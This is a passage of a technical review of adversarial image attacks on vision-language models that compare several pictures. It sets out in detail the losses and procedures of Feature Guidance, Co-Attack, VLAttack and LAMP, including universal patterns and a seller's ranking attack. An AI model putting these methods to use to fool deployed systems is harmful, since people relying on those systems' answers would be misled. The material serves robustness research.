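A single perturbation can move $r$ away from the first candidate and towards the second. With a budget of 4/255, this steered nearly every item to the wrong candidate. The accuracy of one CLIP encoder fell from 85.1% to 0.0%, and that of DINO, another widely used encoder, fell from 90.2% to 1.1%. *LipSim* (2023) reports a similar result for the DreamSim metric. Its accuracy fell by half at a total (Euclidean) perturbation length of 0.5, and to zero at 2.0. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 2.0 changes each value by about 1.3 levels out of 255.

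Some comparison questions have a reference image that the others are compared with. In "Which of these photos shows the same building as the first?", the reference is the first photo, which is especially useful for an attacker to control. Other questions, such as "Which picture shows more dogs?", have no reference.

### Should the images get the same pattern?

An attacker might prefer to compute one pattern and add it to both images. In the simple model, the margin then changes by

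$$\Delta D \approx \delta \cdot (g_1 - g_2)$$

Where the two gradients have the same sign, the shared pattern raises or lowers both scores together, so its effects on $D$ partly cancel. If the gradients are identical, the pattern has no effect on $D$.

In the earlier example, suppose that all the entries of each gradient are the same size and that the two gradients have the same sign at half of the pixel values. The norm of $g_1 - g_2$ is then 20, and a shared pattern lowers $D$ by at most 0.63, which is no better than altering the first picture alone. If the signs agree everywhere, a shared pattern lowers $D$ by at most 0.16. It can flip the answer only if the signs agree at fewer than about 21% of the values.

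This is awkward for universal perturbations. A pattern that makes a model see more dogs in almost any photograph is just the kind that cancels out when the question is which of two photographs has more dogs. It would work much better on a question about the total, because the two changes then add up:

$$\Delta\big(s(x_1) + s(x_2)\big) \approx \delta \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$$

Someone who doesn't know the question in advance therefore has a reason to learn different patterns for different images, as Ishmam and colleagues do.

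*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) compared shared and separate patterns. Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next, so estimating it also requires two images. The attack was meant to make five networks report no motion, using an average change of 0.5% of the colour range. The table gives the average distance between the reported motion and zero motion, so lower means a stronger attack.

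| Network | Separate patterns, one frame pair | Shared pattern, one frame pair | Separate patterns, universal | Shared pattern, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 | 4.16 | 22.03 | 20.49 |
| SpyNet | 4.54 | 5.84 | 14.57 | 14.19 |
| PWCNet | 4.28 | 3.82 | 19.13 | 18.99 |
| RAFT | 3.76 | 5.35 | 28.88 | 28.53 |
| GMA | 3.59 | 4.78 | 28.49 | 27.17 |

When the attack computed patterns for one specific pair of frames, separate patterns were clearly better on four of the five networks. With universal patterns, using the same pattern in both frames was better on all five, though by at most 7%. Schmalfuss and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that an identical pattern in both frames might look like a stationary object, which would suit this target. However, they saw the same reversal when the target was motion in the opposite direction.

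Separate patterns are allowed to be identical, so the best separate pair can't be worse than the best shared pattern. The reversal therefore probably means the optimiser failed to find the best pair. It had twice as many values to adjust, and a universal attack has to find values that work on many frame pairs at once. Separate patterns make a stronger attack possible, but an attacker with little computing time may not find it.

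### Which images does the attacker have to change?

The wording of the question can matter as much as the size of the margin. If both images show a dog, an attacker can make "Both images show a dog" look false by hiding either dog. If neither image shows a dog, the attacker must fake one in both to make the sentence look true.

Suppose the model has a separate margin for each image, $m_1$ and $m_2$, which is positive when it sees a dog. The margin for the whole sentence is then the smaller of the two:

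$$m_{\text{both}} = \min(m_1, m_2), \qquad m_{\text{at least one}} = \max(m_1, m_2)$$

If both margins are 0.5 and the gradient norms are again 20 and 15, the attacker can hide the first dog with a budget of 6.4/255, which is enough to make the sentence look false. If both margins are −0.5, the attacker needs 8.5/255, because both images have to change and the second is harder to change. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker could turn "True" into "False" but not the reverse.

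| Sentence | What the images show | Images to alter for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both images show a dog | a dog in each | either |
| | a dog in the first only | the second |
| | no dogs | both |
| At least one image shows a dog | a dog in each | both |
| | a dog in the first only | the first |
| | no dogs | either |
| There are six dogs in total | four and two | either |
| | four and one | either, by adding one dog |
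| The images show the same number of dogs | three and three | either |
| | three and five | either by two dogs, or both by one |

If a model follows this logic, an attack on one image should flip more correct "True" answers than correct "False" answers for sentences with "both", and more correct "False" answers for sentences with "at least one". A single success rate for the whole dataset would hide this difference.

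Questions about equality also show where the simple model fails. Write the margin for "the same number" as

$$m_{\text{same}} = \tfrac{1}{2} - |c_1 - c_2|$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the model's counts. When the counts are equal, pushing either one in either direction can break the equality. When they are unequal, the right direction depends on the other image. A picture with three dogs has to gain two if its companion has five, and lose two if its companion has one. Pushing both counts up by the same amount achieves nothing.

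A model that only adds up one score from each image cannot always judge correctly whether two images show the same number of dogs. Suppose its margin is $a(c_1) + b(c_2)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the numbers of dogs and a positive margin means "True". The correct answer is "True" when both images show one dog or both show two, so $a(1)+b(1)$ and $a(2)+b(2)$ must be positive, and so must their sum. The correct answer is "False" when one image shows one dog and the other shows two, so $a(1)+b(2)$ and $a(2)+b(1)$ must be negative, and so must their sum. This is impossible because both sums contain the same four terms. In a model that answers correctly, the effect of one image must therefore depend on the other, and an attack has to take both into account.

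Attacks that only push image features away from their original values, as Yin and colleagues do, can leave a comparison unchanged. If the changes lower both pictures' scores equally, the result of the comparison stays the same, even when the features have moved a long way. In single-image classification on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Zheng and colleagues found that pushing features away from the correct class lowered accuracy more than pushing them away from their original values. The advantage should be greater for comparisons, where more of the possible changes leave the answer the same.

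The table describes what would fool a model that reads each image and then applies the sentence to what it has read. An attack that targets the model's answer doesn't need to follow these steps. There may be an easier way to change the answer that doesn't correspond to any consistent misreading of the images. For example, the attack might make the model judge "Both images show a dog" to be true without adding anything the model would call a dog if asked.

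### What if the attacker doesn't know the other images?

An attack on a single image maximises the loss for one known input, $L(f(x+\delta, t), y)$, where $f$ is the model, $t$ the question and $y$ the correct answer. Someone who posts one picture on a web page knows neither its companion images $C$ nor the order $\pi$ in which the model will receive them. They have to maximise the average loss over both:

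$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{C,\,\pi}\Big[L\big(f(\pi(x+\delta,\, C),\, t),\; y(x, C, \pi)\big)\Big]$$

The correct answer is now also uncertain, since the same photo may be the right choice in one set and the wrong choice in another. If the attacker doesn't know the question either, they have to average over questions too. If they alter several images, $\delta$ becomes a set of patterns.

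*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a standard way to optimise an attack's average effect under varying conditions. Ordinary adversarial images often stopped working when the camera angle changed, so the method draws random transformations at every step and follows the average of the gradients computed through them. An attacker on a comparison task can do the same by randomly drawing the other images and the order in which all the images appear. This only works well if the other images used to optimise the attack resemble those the model will later see.

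Averaging weakens the attack when the goal is any wrong answer. In the simple model, the attacker should lower their picture's score when it is the correct choice and raise it when it isn't. If each case occurs half the time and the margins are similar, the two gradients cancel at the start. The attack can still push the score in one direction until the model always or never picks the picture, but the model will then be wrong only half the time. To do better, the perturbation would have to change how the model processes the companion images, which is possible when attention connects the images but not when each is scored separately.

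A seller who wants their photo to win has an easier problem. Raising its score helps whatever the other photos are and wherever it appears among them, so the seller can compute a useful perturbation without knowing the rival photos. However, they can't be sure the perturbation is strong enough to beat those photos.

Image-ranking systems provide an early test of how much strength an attack loses when one perturbation has to work in several situations. Such a system turns a query image and a collection of candidates into vectors, then lists the candidates by their distance from the query. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, wrote the desired order as a set of inequalities. To raise candidate $c$ for every query $q$ in a set $Q$, they minimised

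$$L = \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{x \in X} \big[\,d(q, c) - d(q, x)\,\big]_+$$

where $X$ is the collection, $d$ is the distance between vectors, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Each term is a two-image margin between the attacker's candidate and one rival. Once the candidate beats a rival, that term drops to zero and the attack concentrates on the rivals still ahead. Swapping the two distances gives the attack that lowers a candidate.

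Zhou and colleagues tested these white-box attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and eBay product photos. The table gives ranks as percentages, from 0% at the top of the list to 100% at the bottom. Candidates started at about 50% in the attacks that raised their rank and at about 2% in the attacks that lowered it.

| Images and budget | Goal | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries |
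|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 76.5/255 | raise | 2.1% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| Clothes, 25.5/255 | raise | 3.7% | 10.5% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Products, 2.6/255 | raise | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Digits, 76.5/255 | lower | 93.9% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Clothes, 25.5/255 | lower | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Products, 2.6/255 | lower | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Raising a candidate's rank got harder as the number of queries grew, while lowering it got hardly any harder. This is partly because Zhou and colleagues chose the queries differently for the two attacks. They drew the queries for the raising attack at random, and a vector can't be close to ten scattered points at once. For the lowering attack, they used only queries that the candidate was already very close to, so one move could take it away from all of them.

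The product results are striking for such a small budget, but even without an attack, the ranking model put a photo of the right product first only 63.1% of the time. The attacker also knew the queries and the rival images, unlike someone posting a picture on a web page. All of these systems are much simpler than current VLMs, so the results show how the attacks behave but not how often they would succeed today.

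Altering the query instead of a candidate also changes the ranks of other candidates, because every candidate is compared with the query. Zhou and colleagues warn that a search for a lamp might start returning shelves and toasters. In a test on digits, an altered query raised a chosen candidate from 50% to 0.2% of the way down the list, but the five candidates that should have come first dropped to an average position of 33.6%. When the researchers added a loss term to keep those five near the top, they stayed at 3.6%, but the chosen candidate reached only 6.3%.

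Zhou and colleagues also computed universal patterns for the digits. The one for raising candidates moved them from 50% to 18.1%, compared with 2.1% for patterns computed one image at a time. The one for lowering candidates moved them only from 0.6% to 9.5%, while individual patterns moved them from 2.1% to 93.9%. The paper describes the loss of strength as slight, which doesn't fit the result for lowering. The universal patterns worked almost equally well on digits not used to compute them, reaching 18.5% and 9.4%.

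## How well do attacks work when the attacker can alter both images of a pair?

An attacker who has the model's weights and can alter both photographs can make almost every NLVR2 answer wrong. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues lowered BEiT3's accuracy from 83.54% to 0.93% by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range. Co-Attack, the strongest older attack in their comparison, lowered it only to 54.77%, even though it changed a word of the sentence as well as the images. Both attacks had the same pixel limit and number of steps, so the gap most likely comes from what each one optimises.

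### Two ways to push a feature vector

Let $E(x)$ be the feature vector that a model computes for an image $x$, and $x'$ the altered image. The older approach, feature deviation, pushes the new vector away from the old one by maximising

$$L_{dev} = -E(x') \cdot E(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{dev}}{\partial E(x')} = -E(x)$$

Nothing in this loss refers to the answer. The Feature Guidance Attack of Zheng and colleagues uses a guiding vector $\omega_k$ for each possible answer and pushes the image's vector away from the one for the correct answer, $\omega_y$:

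$$L_{gui} = -\ln \frac{\exp(E(x') \cdot \omega_y)}{\sum_{k} \exp(E(x') \cdot \omega_k)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{gui}}{\partial E(x')} = -\omega_y + \sum_{k} p_k\, \omega_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives to answer $k$. (The full formula averages over several correct vectors because, in image search for instance, one picture can match several captions.) The first term of the gradient pushes the vector away from the correct answer, and the second pulls it towards the others, most strongly towards the closest one. In a test on CIFAR-10, the model mostly assigned the altered images to the class that had been its second choice.

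NLVR2 has only two answers. If $\omega_c$ is the vector for the correct one and $\omega_w$ the vector for the wrong one, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L_{gui}}{\partial E(x')} = p_w\,(\omega_w - \omega_c)$$

which points straight from the correct answer to the wrong one. The factor $p_w$ is tiny when the model is confident, but this hardly matters because PGD uses only signs. The loss itself becomes $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. This is the ordinary training loss, so on NLVR2 the Feature Guidance Attack is standard PGD under another name. The guiding vectors are a bigger change on tasks such as image search, which have no fixed list of answers.

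The two approaches can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose feature vectors have two entries, with $(1, 0)$ for "True" and $(-1, 0)$ for "False". The margin is then twice the first entry, and the second entry doesn't affect the answer. Both attacks start from the same feature vector, and each moves it two units along its own gradient.

| | Feature vector | Dot product with the old vector | Margin | Answer |
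|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (1, 4) | 17.0 | 2.0 | True |
| Feature deviation | (0.51, 2.06) | 8.8 | 1.0 | True |
| Feature guidance | (−1, 4) | 15.0 | −2.0 | False |

By its own measure, deviation changes the features more than guidance does, but most of that change is in an entry that doesn't affect the answer. Deviation would have to move the feature vector more than 4.1 units to flip the answer, while guidance needs just over 1 unit. A real attacker controls pixels and can't move the feature vector to any point they choose, so the actual difference depends on the model.

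### The attack on BEiT3

BEiT3 joins its encodings of the two photographs, and a nonlinear layer turns them into one final vector. The classifier compares this vector with a weight vector for each of the two answers. Zheng and colleagues use those weight vectors to guide the attack. Each step computes the gradient of the model's single decision with respect to both photographs and updates both.

This coordinates the two perturbations automatically, because both lower the same margin and the attack recomputes both gradients after every step.

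These are the results on the NLVR2 development set:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Steps on the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | – | 83.54% |
| Text only | one word | – | 69.59% |
| Feature deviation | images | 10 | 63.10% |
| Text and deviation, computed separately | images and one word | 10 | 58.43% |
| Co-Attack | images and one word | 10 | 54.77% |
| Feature Guidance | both images | 10 | 0.93% |
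| Feature Guidance with text | both images and one word | 10 | 0.52% |
| Feature Guidance, single step | both images | 1 | 27.60% |
| Single step with text | both images and one word | 1 | 19.15% |
| Feature Guidance, capped total change | both images | 20 | 1.46% |
| Feature Guidance, patch | 2% of the image area | 100 | 7.59% |

All the image attacks except the last two can change each pixel value by at most 2/255. The second-to-last instead caps the sum of all changes at 255, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. That is enough to switch 255 of the image's well over 100,000 values from one extreme to the other. The patch attack puts its patch in a random place. Results on the public test set are nearly the same, with Feature Guidance lowering accuracy to 1.15%.

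A single step of Feature Guidance did more damage than ten steps of any of the older attacks. The budget may also have been larger than necessary. Zheng and colleagues varied it only for image-text retrieval, in which BEiT3 normally puts a correct caption first for 96.3% of photographs. Ten steps lowered this to 20.3% at a budget of 0.5/255 and to 1.0% at 1/255. An ordinary image file can't store a change of half a level, so images from the 0.5/255 attack would need rounding before anyone could post them online.

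Zheng and colleagues state that Feature Guidance updates both photographs, but they don't say whether the two older attacks (the deviation attack and Co-Attack) did. If those attacks altered only one photograph, the comparison is partly unfair. Access to the second photograph would still not explain an accuracy of 0.93%, because destroying the information in both would leave the model guessing, with an accuracy of around 50%.

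The attack changes the text by replacing one word, which can change whether an NLVR2 sentence is true. If "left" becomes "right", or "two" becomes "three", the correct answer may change, and a model that answers the new sentence correctly then counts as fooled. The image-only rows avoid this problem because they leave the sentence unchanged.

### How Co-Attack coordinates a picture and a sentence

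Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) introduced Co-Attack in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They noticed that an image change and a text change can work against each other. In one of their examples, altering only the image changed the model's answer, but altering both the image and the text independently did not.

Their solution is to change the text first, because it is harder to optimise, and then to compute the image perturbation with the new text in place. If $t$ is the old text, $t'$ the new one and $E(x, t)$ the vector that represents image and text together, the image attack maximises

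$$D\big(E(x', t'),\, E(x, t')\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E(x', t'),\, E(x, t)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two vectors are (it is a KL divergence) and $\alpha$ is 3. The first term is the effect of the image change alone, and the second is the combined effect of both changes. Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the two movements in feature space. It ranged from 0 to 180 degrees when they computed the changes separately, and was mostly below 90 degrees with Co-Attack, which means that the two changes mostly reinforced each other.

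An attacker's changes to two images can interfere with each other, but Zhang and colleagues tested Co-Attack only on tasks that use one image at a time, so all the Co-Attack results on NLVR2, a two-image task, come from later papers.

### Destroying information and reversing a decision

BEiT3's accuracy under Co-Attack is 54.77%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An attack that only destroys information cannot be expected to push accuracy below chance, so a stronger attack of this kind would lower it by about five more points and then have no further effect.

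Feature Guidance lowers accuracy far below 50% because it reverses the answers. Swapping every "True" and "False" in the attacked model's output would give 99% accuracy, far higher than the unattacked model's. The extra accuracy comes from the attacker, who used each item's correct label to choose which answer to push the model toward. The attack left BEiT3's original errors wrong and made about 99% of its correct answers wrong.

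An attacker without the labels could push each item away from the model's answer on the unaltered images. If this worked as well as an attack that uses the labels, it would also turn most of the model's original mistakes into correct answers. Accuracy would then be about 17%, which would make the attack look much weaker even though it was just as strong.

Co-Attack's effect on individual items is harder to work out. With accuracy at 54.77%, the attack could have made as few as 34% of the originally correct answers wrong, if it corrected none of the wrong ones, or as many as 54%, if it corrected all of them.

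Most NLVR2 sentences appear with four different pairs of photographs, and counting how many of the four a model gets right is a simple way to tell these outcomes apart. A model that can no longer use the images and always answers "True" gets exactly two right, because the sentence is true of two of the pairs. A model that guesses gets anywhere from zero to four right, most often two. A model whose decisions the attacker has reversed gets none right.

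Consistency, the dataset's official second score, wouldn't show this. It groups items that share a sentence, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains, and counts a sentence only if the model gets every one of its items right. A model that always answers "True" and a model with reversed answers would both score close to zero. Even without an attack, *VisualBERT* scored 26.9% on consistency, compared with 67.3% on individual items in the hidden test set.

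### Do the same attacks work on single images?

Zheng and colleagues also ran their attacks on three single-image tasks. In visual entailment, the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In visual question answering, it answers a question about a picture. In visual grounding, it finds the part of the picture that a phrase describes. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

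| Attack | Entailment | Question answering | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 75.8% | 58.4% |
| Text only | 55.1% | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| Feature deviation | 42.7% | 52.8% | 45.8% |
| Co-Attack | 19.4% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| Feature Guidance | 5.7% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Feature Guidance with text | 2.8% | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| Feature Guidance, patch | 5.2% | 51.2% | 55.9% |

Results on entailment are much like those on NLVR2. The three answers are about equally common, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Feature deviation leaves the model's accuracy somewhat above that, and Feature Guidance reduces it to far below.

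Co-Attack also lowers accuracy to well below chance here, which it did not do on NLVR2. This may be because, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, Zhang and colleagues used a version that targets the answer scores instead of the combined feature vector. Zheng and colleagues don't specify which version they ran on NLVR2. If they used the version that targets features, the 54.77% result understates what Co-Attack can do.

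Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. They attacked ALBEF, an older model, on entailment, using only pairs in which the picture supports the sentence. With only the image altered, pushing the combined features away from their old values had a success rate of 42.28%, while PGD on the answer loss reached 77.30%. The model, dataset and budget were the same, so this is probably cleaner evidence than the NLVR2 comparison that the loss is important.

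Feature Guidance worked less well on the other two tasks. In question answering, altering the image this way did less damage than changing one word of the question. The wording of a question often narrows down the answer a lot, and changing a word can also change the right answer. In grounding, the answer is a location that the model reads off a heat map. The loss only lowers the model's confidence that the picture and the phrase match, so the attack targets the location only indirectly. The patch had hardly any effect on grounding, although it left less than 8% of answers correct on NLVR2.

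Feature Guidance works best when its loss is also the rule the model uses to choose an answer. The near-zero score on NLVR2 is weak evidence that comparisons are more fragile than questions about one picture, because the score on visual entailment, which uses one picture, fell almost as far. The tasks also used different models (BEiT3 for NLVR2 and ALBEF for the rest), and an attacker who can alter two pictures has twice as many pixels to change. A fairer test would ask one model true-or-false questions about single pictures and about pairs, and find the smallest perturbation budget that flips each answer.

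### What if the attacker doesn't have the target's weights?

An attacker who has only the public version of a model, and not the version a company has fine-tuned for NLVR2, lacks the weight vectors for "True" and "False" that Feature Guidance needs as guides, because the public model has no true-or-false classifier.

VLAttack is designed for this situation. Yin and colleagues compute the perturbation on the public model with what they call a block-wise similarity attack. It compares the clean and altered images at every layer (or block) of the model, and lowers the total

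$$L = \sum_{i,j} \cos\big(F_{i,j}(x),\, F_{i,j}(x')\big) + \sum_{k,l} \cos\big(G_{k,l}(x, t),\, G_{k,l}(x', t)\big)$$

Here $F_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th feature vector in block $i$ of the image encoder, and $G_{k,l}$ is the $l$-th image token in block $k$ of the part that processes image and text together. This is feature deviation applied to all the intermediate results instead of only the last one. The researchers expect features that are badly wrong at every level to stay wrong after further training.

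The full attack also changes the text, and it has three stages:

1. It runs 20 steps on the image and asks the target for an answer. If the answer has changed, it stops.
2. It goes back to the clean image and tries replacing one word, keeping only sentences whose measured similarity to the original is above 0.95. It sends each of these to the target and stops if one works.
3. It ranks the failed sentences by their similarity to the original and goes through them in turn. For each one it updates the altered image a little further and queries the target again, until something works or it has used up another 20 steps.

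The tests on NLVR2 used two models, ViLT (2021) and BLIP (2022), with a budget of 16/255. They included only items that the model had answered correctly.

| Attack | What it changes | ViLT | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-wise similarity alone | image | 52.17% | 27.16% |
| BERT-Attack | one word | 32.18% | 33.08% |
| Co-Attack | image and one word | 42.04% | 8.70% |
| VLAttack | image and one word | 66.65% | 52.66% |

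The image attack alone fooled ViLT on 52.17% of items, which is about what guessing would produce. Yin and colleagues also tried two optimisers that usually produce stronger attacks, and got 52.32% and 52.30%. A rate of about 52% looks like the limit for an attack that destroys information, though the two optimisers hardly raised the rate on question answering either, where there is no such limit. BLIP's rate was far below the limit, so much of the information in its images survived.

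VLAttack succeeds on more than 50% of ViLT's items by making more than one attempt on each. On a true-or-false item, an attacker who can make the model guess once succeeds half the time, and one who can make it guess twice and keep the better result succeeds three times out of four. If the image attack and the text attack failed independently, trying both would succeed on 67.6% of ViLT's items and 51.3% of BLIP's, close to VLAttack's actual rates. The two attacks probably tend to fail on the same items, in which case trying both would succeed less often than this, and the joint search in VLAttack's third stage would account for some of its success. Yin and colleagues found that removing that search lowered the success rate. Most of the improvement could still come from making more attempts.

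Success rates can also mislead because an answer can change without becoming wrong if several answers are acceptable. VLAttack's measured success rate against ViLT on question answering was 78.05%, but crowdworkers who checked 650 of the answers called only 287 (44%) definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct. When the only answers are "True" and "False", a correct answer that changes becomes wrong, unless the changed word also changes whether the sentence is true. A similarity threshold of 0.95 may not prevent that, since two long sentences that differ only in a number can be very similar overall.

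### A surrogate trained for the attack

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, train their own surrogate model, so they don't need a public version of the target and don't query it. The surrogate turns an image and a question into one vector, and is trained to place that vector close to the vector of the correct answer and far from those of other answers. The attack then changes the image and the text together to make their joint vector less similar to the correct answer's vector. It can therefore use the correct answer to guide its changes, which the block-wise attack can't do.

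With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack fooled ViLT on 73.32% of NLVR2 items, BLIP on 58.45% and GIT on 54.54%. Every target model had answered all 1,000 items correctly before the attack.

These rates look better than VLAttack's, but they don't show that the method is stronger. The text attack can change any number of words. It penalizes odd phrasing and changes in meaning but sets no firm limit on them, so some of the new sentences may have a different correct answer. Ramesh Babu and colleagues also appear to have copied most of their baseline figures from the VLAttack paper, which used different items and twice the budget. The rates they list for Co-Attack and VLAttack on GIT (18.66% and 41.78%) are identical to those Yin and colleagues reported for a different model, OFA, on visual entailment. Ramesh Babu and colleagues don't report a result for the image attack alone, which would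 have been the most useful number for judging whether the surrogate can reverse a comparison.

Neither paper describes what happens to the second photograph. Both describe an attack on one image and one text, using a surrogate model that takes only one image at a time. The simplest way to extend such an attack to NLVR2 would be to attack each photograph separately, paired with the sentence, which would alter both photographs but couldn't coordinate the changes. If the researchers altered only one photograph, the success rates are more impressive than they look, but they don't show how well attacks work when both can be altered.

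### How much of this applies to current models?

ViLT, BLIP, GIT and BEiT3 all date from 2021 or 2022 and are small by current standards. For NLVR2, researchers trained versions of them to choose between two answers. The results are mainly of historical interest. They show that an attacker can reverse a comparison almost completely under ideal conditions for the attack.

None of these papers repeats the experiment on a VLM that reads both images in one sequence and answers in words. The 2025 framework still used the older models. In 2026, Ishmam and colleagues attacked newer multi-image models on NLVR2, but with fixed patterns that can't be adapted to each item's answer. Their success rates therefore don't show whether an attacker could reverse the model's decision on each item.

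For an open model, the experiment would be easy to set up, since PGD can alter both images to lower the margin between the words "True" and "False", as on BEiT3. The method doesn't depend on BEiT3's design, so accuracy would probably fall well below 50% again, though perhaps not to 1% with such small perturbations. The result is harder to predict for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its answer depends on many words it hasn't yet produced when the attacker computes the gradient. A perturbation that flips an immediate answer may not flip one that comes after several sentences of reasoning.

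To attack a closed model, the attacker has to compute the attack on another model and transfer it, which can greatly reduce the success rate. Zheng and colleagues measured transfer on image-text retrieval, using a version of Feature Guidance that also changes one word and resizes the images during the attack. Attacks computed on ALBEF succeeded on 99% of caption searches by ALBEF itself, 47% by TCL, which has the same architecture but different weights, and 36% by a CLIP model. Attacks computed on CLIP succeeded on 13% of searches by ALBEF.

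## Can altering only some of the images spoil the answer?

Altering a few of many images can probably spoil the answer, but the evidence comes almost entirely from one attack, LAMP. Ishmam and colleagues tested it on MVBench, a set of questions about short videos that a model sees as eight frames. LAMP normally alters two images per question, which would leave six of the eight frames untouched. The open model Mantis-CLIP got 78% of the questions wrong under attack, compared with about 52% normally and 73% for random guessing.

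LAMP's two patterns are universal perturbations, so the attacker can add them to any images without knowing the question, the other images or the target model.

### The five losses

Ishmam and colleagues keep the surrogate model's weights fixed and adjust only the patterns, so as to minimise a weighted sum of five losses:

$$L = L_{token} + L_{hidden} + L_{att} + 1.2\,L_{ctg} + 1.2\,L_{index}$$

Setting all five weights to 1 makes almost no difference.

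The first loss makes wrong answers more likely. If $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th correct token, then

$$L_{token} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(1 - P_i)$$

The usual attack instead raises $-\log P_i$. For a choice between two answers, the slope of LAMP's loss with respect to the margin is $P$, while the slope of the usual loss is $1-P$. When the model assigns 99% probability to the correct answer, LAMP's slope is 0.99 and the usual one is 0.01. These values are reversed when it assigns 99% to the wrong answer. LAMP's loss therefore concentrates on questions the model still gets right, which suits a pattern that has to work on thousands of questions.

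The second loss, $L_{hidden}$, is the cosine similarity between the model's average internal vectors with and without the patterns, averaged over all layers. Lowering it pushes the features away from their clean values. This is feature deviation again, which doesn't depend on the correct answer.

The third loss does something similar to attention. It treats each token's attention weights as a point and measures how far the set of points $S$ from the clean input is from the set $S'$ from the attacked input, using the Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance:

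$$d_H(S, S') = \max\Big\{\max_{a \in S}\,\min_{b \in S'} d(a,b),\;\; \max_{b \in S'}\,\min_{a \in S} d(a,b)\Big\}$$

For every point in one set, the formula finds the nearest point in the other set, and it keeps the largest of these distances. Suppose one token splits its attention 90–10 between two images and another splits it 50–50. If the attack changes the second split to 10–90 and leaves the first alone, the Hausdorff distance is 0.57, while the average change per token is only 0.28. The measure therefore picks up a large change in a few tokens that an average would dilute. (Ishmam and colleagues also describe a relaxed version that takes the $k$-th largest distance.)

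The measure can also miss a change in attention, because it compares sets of weights without tracking which token has which weights. If one token splits its attention 90–10 between two images, another splits it 10–90, and the attack swaps these splits, the distance is zero even though both tokens now attend mainly to the wrong image.

The last two losses are specific to inputs with several images. The contagion loss falls as the clean tokens $C$ pay more attention to the tokens $N$ of the altered images:

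$$L_{ctg} = -\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\;\sum_{i \in C}\;\sum_{j \in N} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in layer $l$ and attention head $h$, and there are $L$ layers with $H$ heads each. A token's attention weights sum to one, so a clean token that attends more to the altered images attends less to other tokens, including those of its own image. The clean tokens include the text tokens, so the loss can fall a long way without any change to the companion images if the question's tokens attend more to the altered images.

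The index loss lowers the attention from image tokens to labels such as "image 1:", which identify each picture. An image's tokens can draw on the label in front of them, so without this loss a pattern might come to depend on a particular label and fail when the attacker's image appears in another position. The loss may also disrupt the answer directly, since a model that can no longer match images to their labels can't reliably answer "Which image shows a more developed place?"

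### Training and results

The surrogate, Mantis-CLIP, is an 8-billion-parameter model that Jiang, He and colleagues presented in *Mantis* (2024) and trained on Mantis-Instruct, a collection of 721,000 multi-image examples. To make their patterns, Ishmam and colleagues went through 17,000 samples from the same collection 20 times with a budget of 12/255, which took about 48 GPU hours. Adding the finished patterns to a test example takes half a second.

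In tests on Mantis-CLIP and six other models, LAMP's patterns had an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks.

| Benchmark | What it asks about | Images per question | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 2 | 39.4% | 59.7% |
| Q-Bench | the visual quality of two images | 2 | 52.5% | 76.0% |
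| BLINK | quick visual judgements | 1.9 on average | 66.9% | 85.7% |
| Mantis-Eval | sizes, weights and similar comparisons | 2.5 on average | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| MVBench | events in a video | 8 | 63.1% | 80.0% |

None of the earlier attacks in this comparison was designed for multi-image tasks. Most, such as Doubly-UAP and CPGC-UAP, are universal perturbations for single-image tasks. Another, Jailbreak-MLLM, is meant to make models produce harmful replies. It computes a separate perturbation for each image, which takes about ten minutes.

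Jiang and colleagues class NLVR2 and Q-Bench as familiar to their models because of what Mantis-Instruct contains, including 86,000 NLVR2 examples. The 17,000 samples may therefore have included questions much like those in the test, which may also have made the patterns more effective on these two benchmarks.

### How many of these errors did the attack cause?

LAMP's success rate appears to count every wrong answer, including those the model would have given anyway. Ishmam and colleagues don't list accuracy without an attack in these tables, but Jiang and colleagues tested most of the same models on the same five benchmarks. The next table combines both papers' results for Mantis-CLIP and gives the share of wrong answers as Ishmam and colleagues add losses one at a time.

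| | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | BLINK | Q-Bench | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44.2% | 15.3% | 52.9% | 34.0% | 51.7% |
| CPGC-UAP, the weakest earlier attack | 51.7% | 19.3% | 56.4% | 39.3% | 54.4% |
| Wrong-token loss only | 59.6% | 30.7% | 64.7% | 52.8% | 61.8% |
| Hidden-state loss added | 63.7% | 36.6% | 69.7% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Attention loss added | 68.7% | 44.4% | 74.3% | 62.1% | 70.7% |
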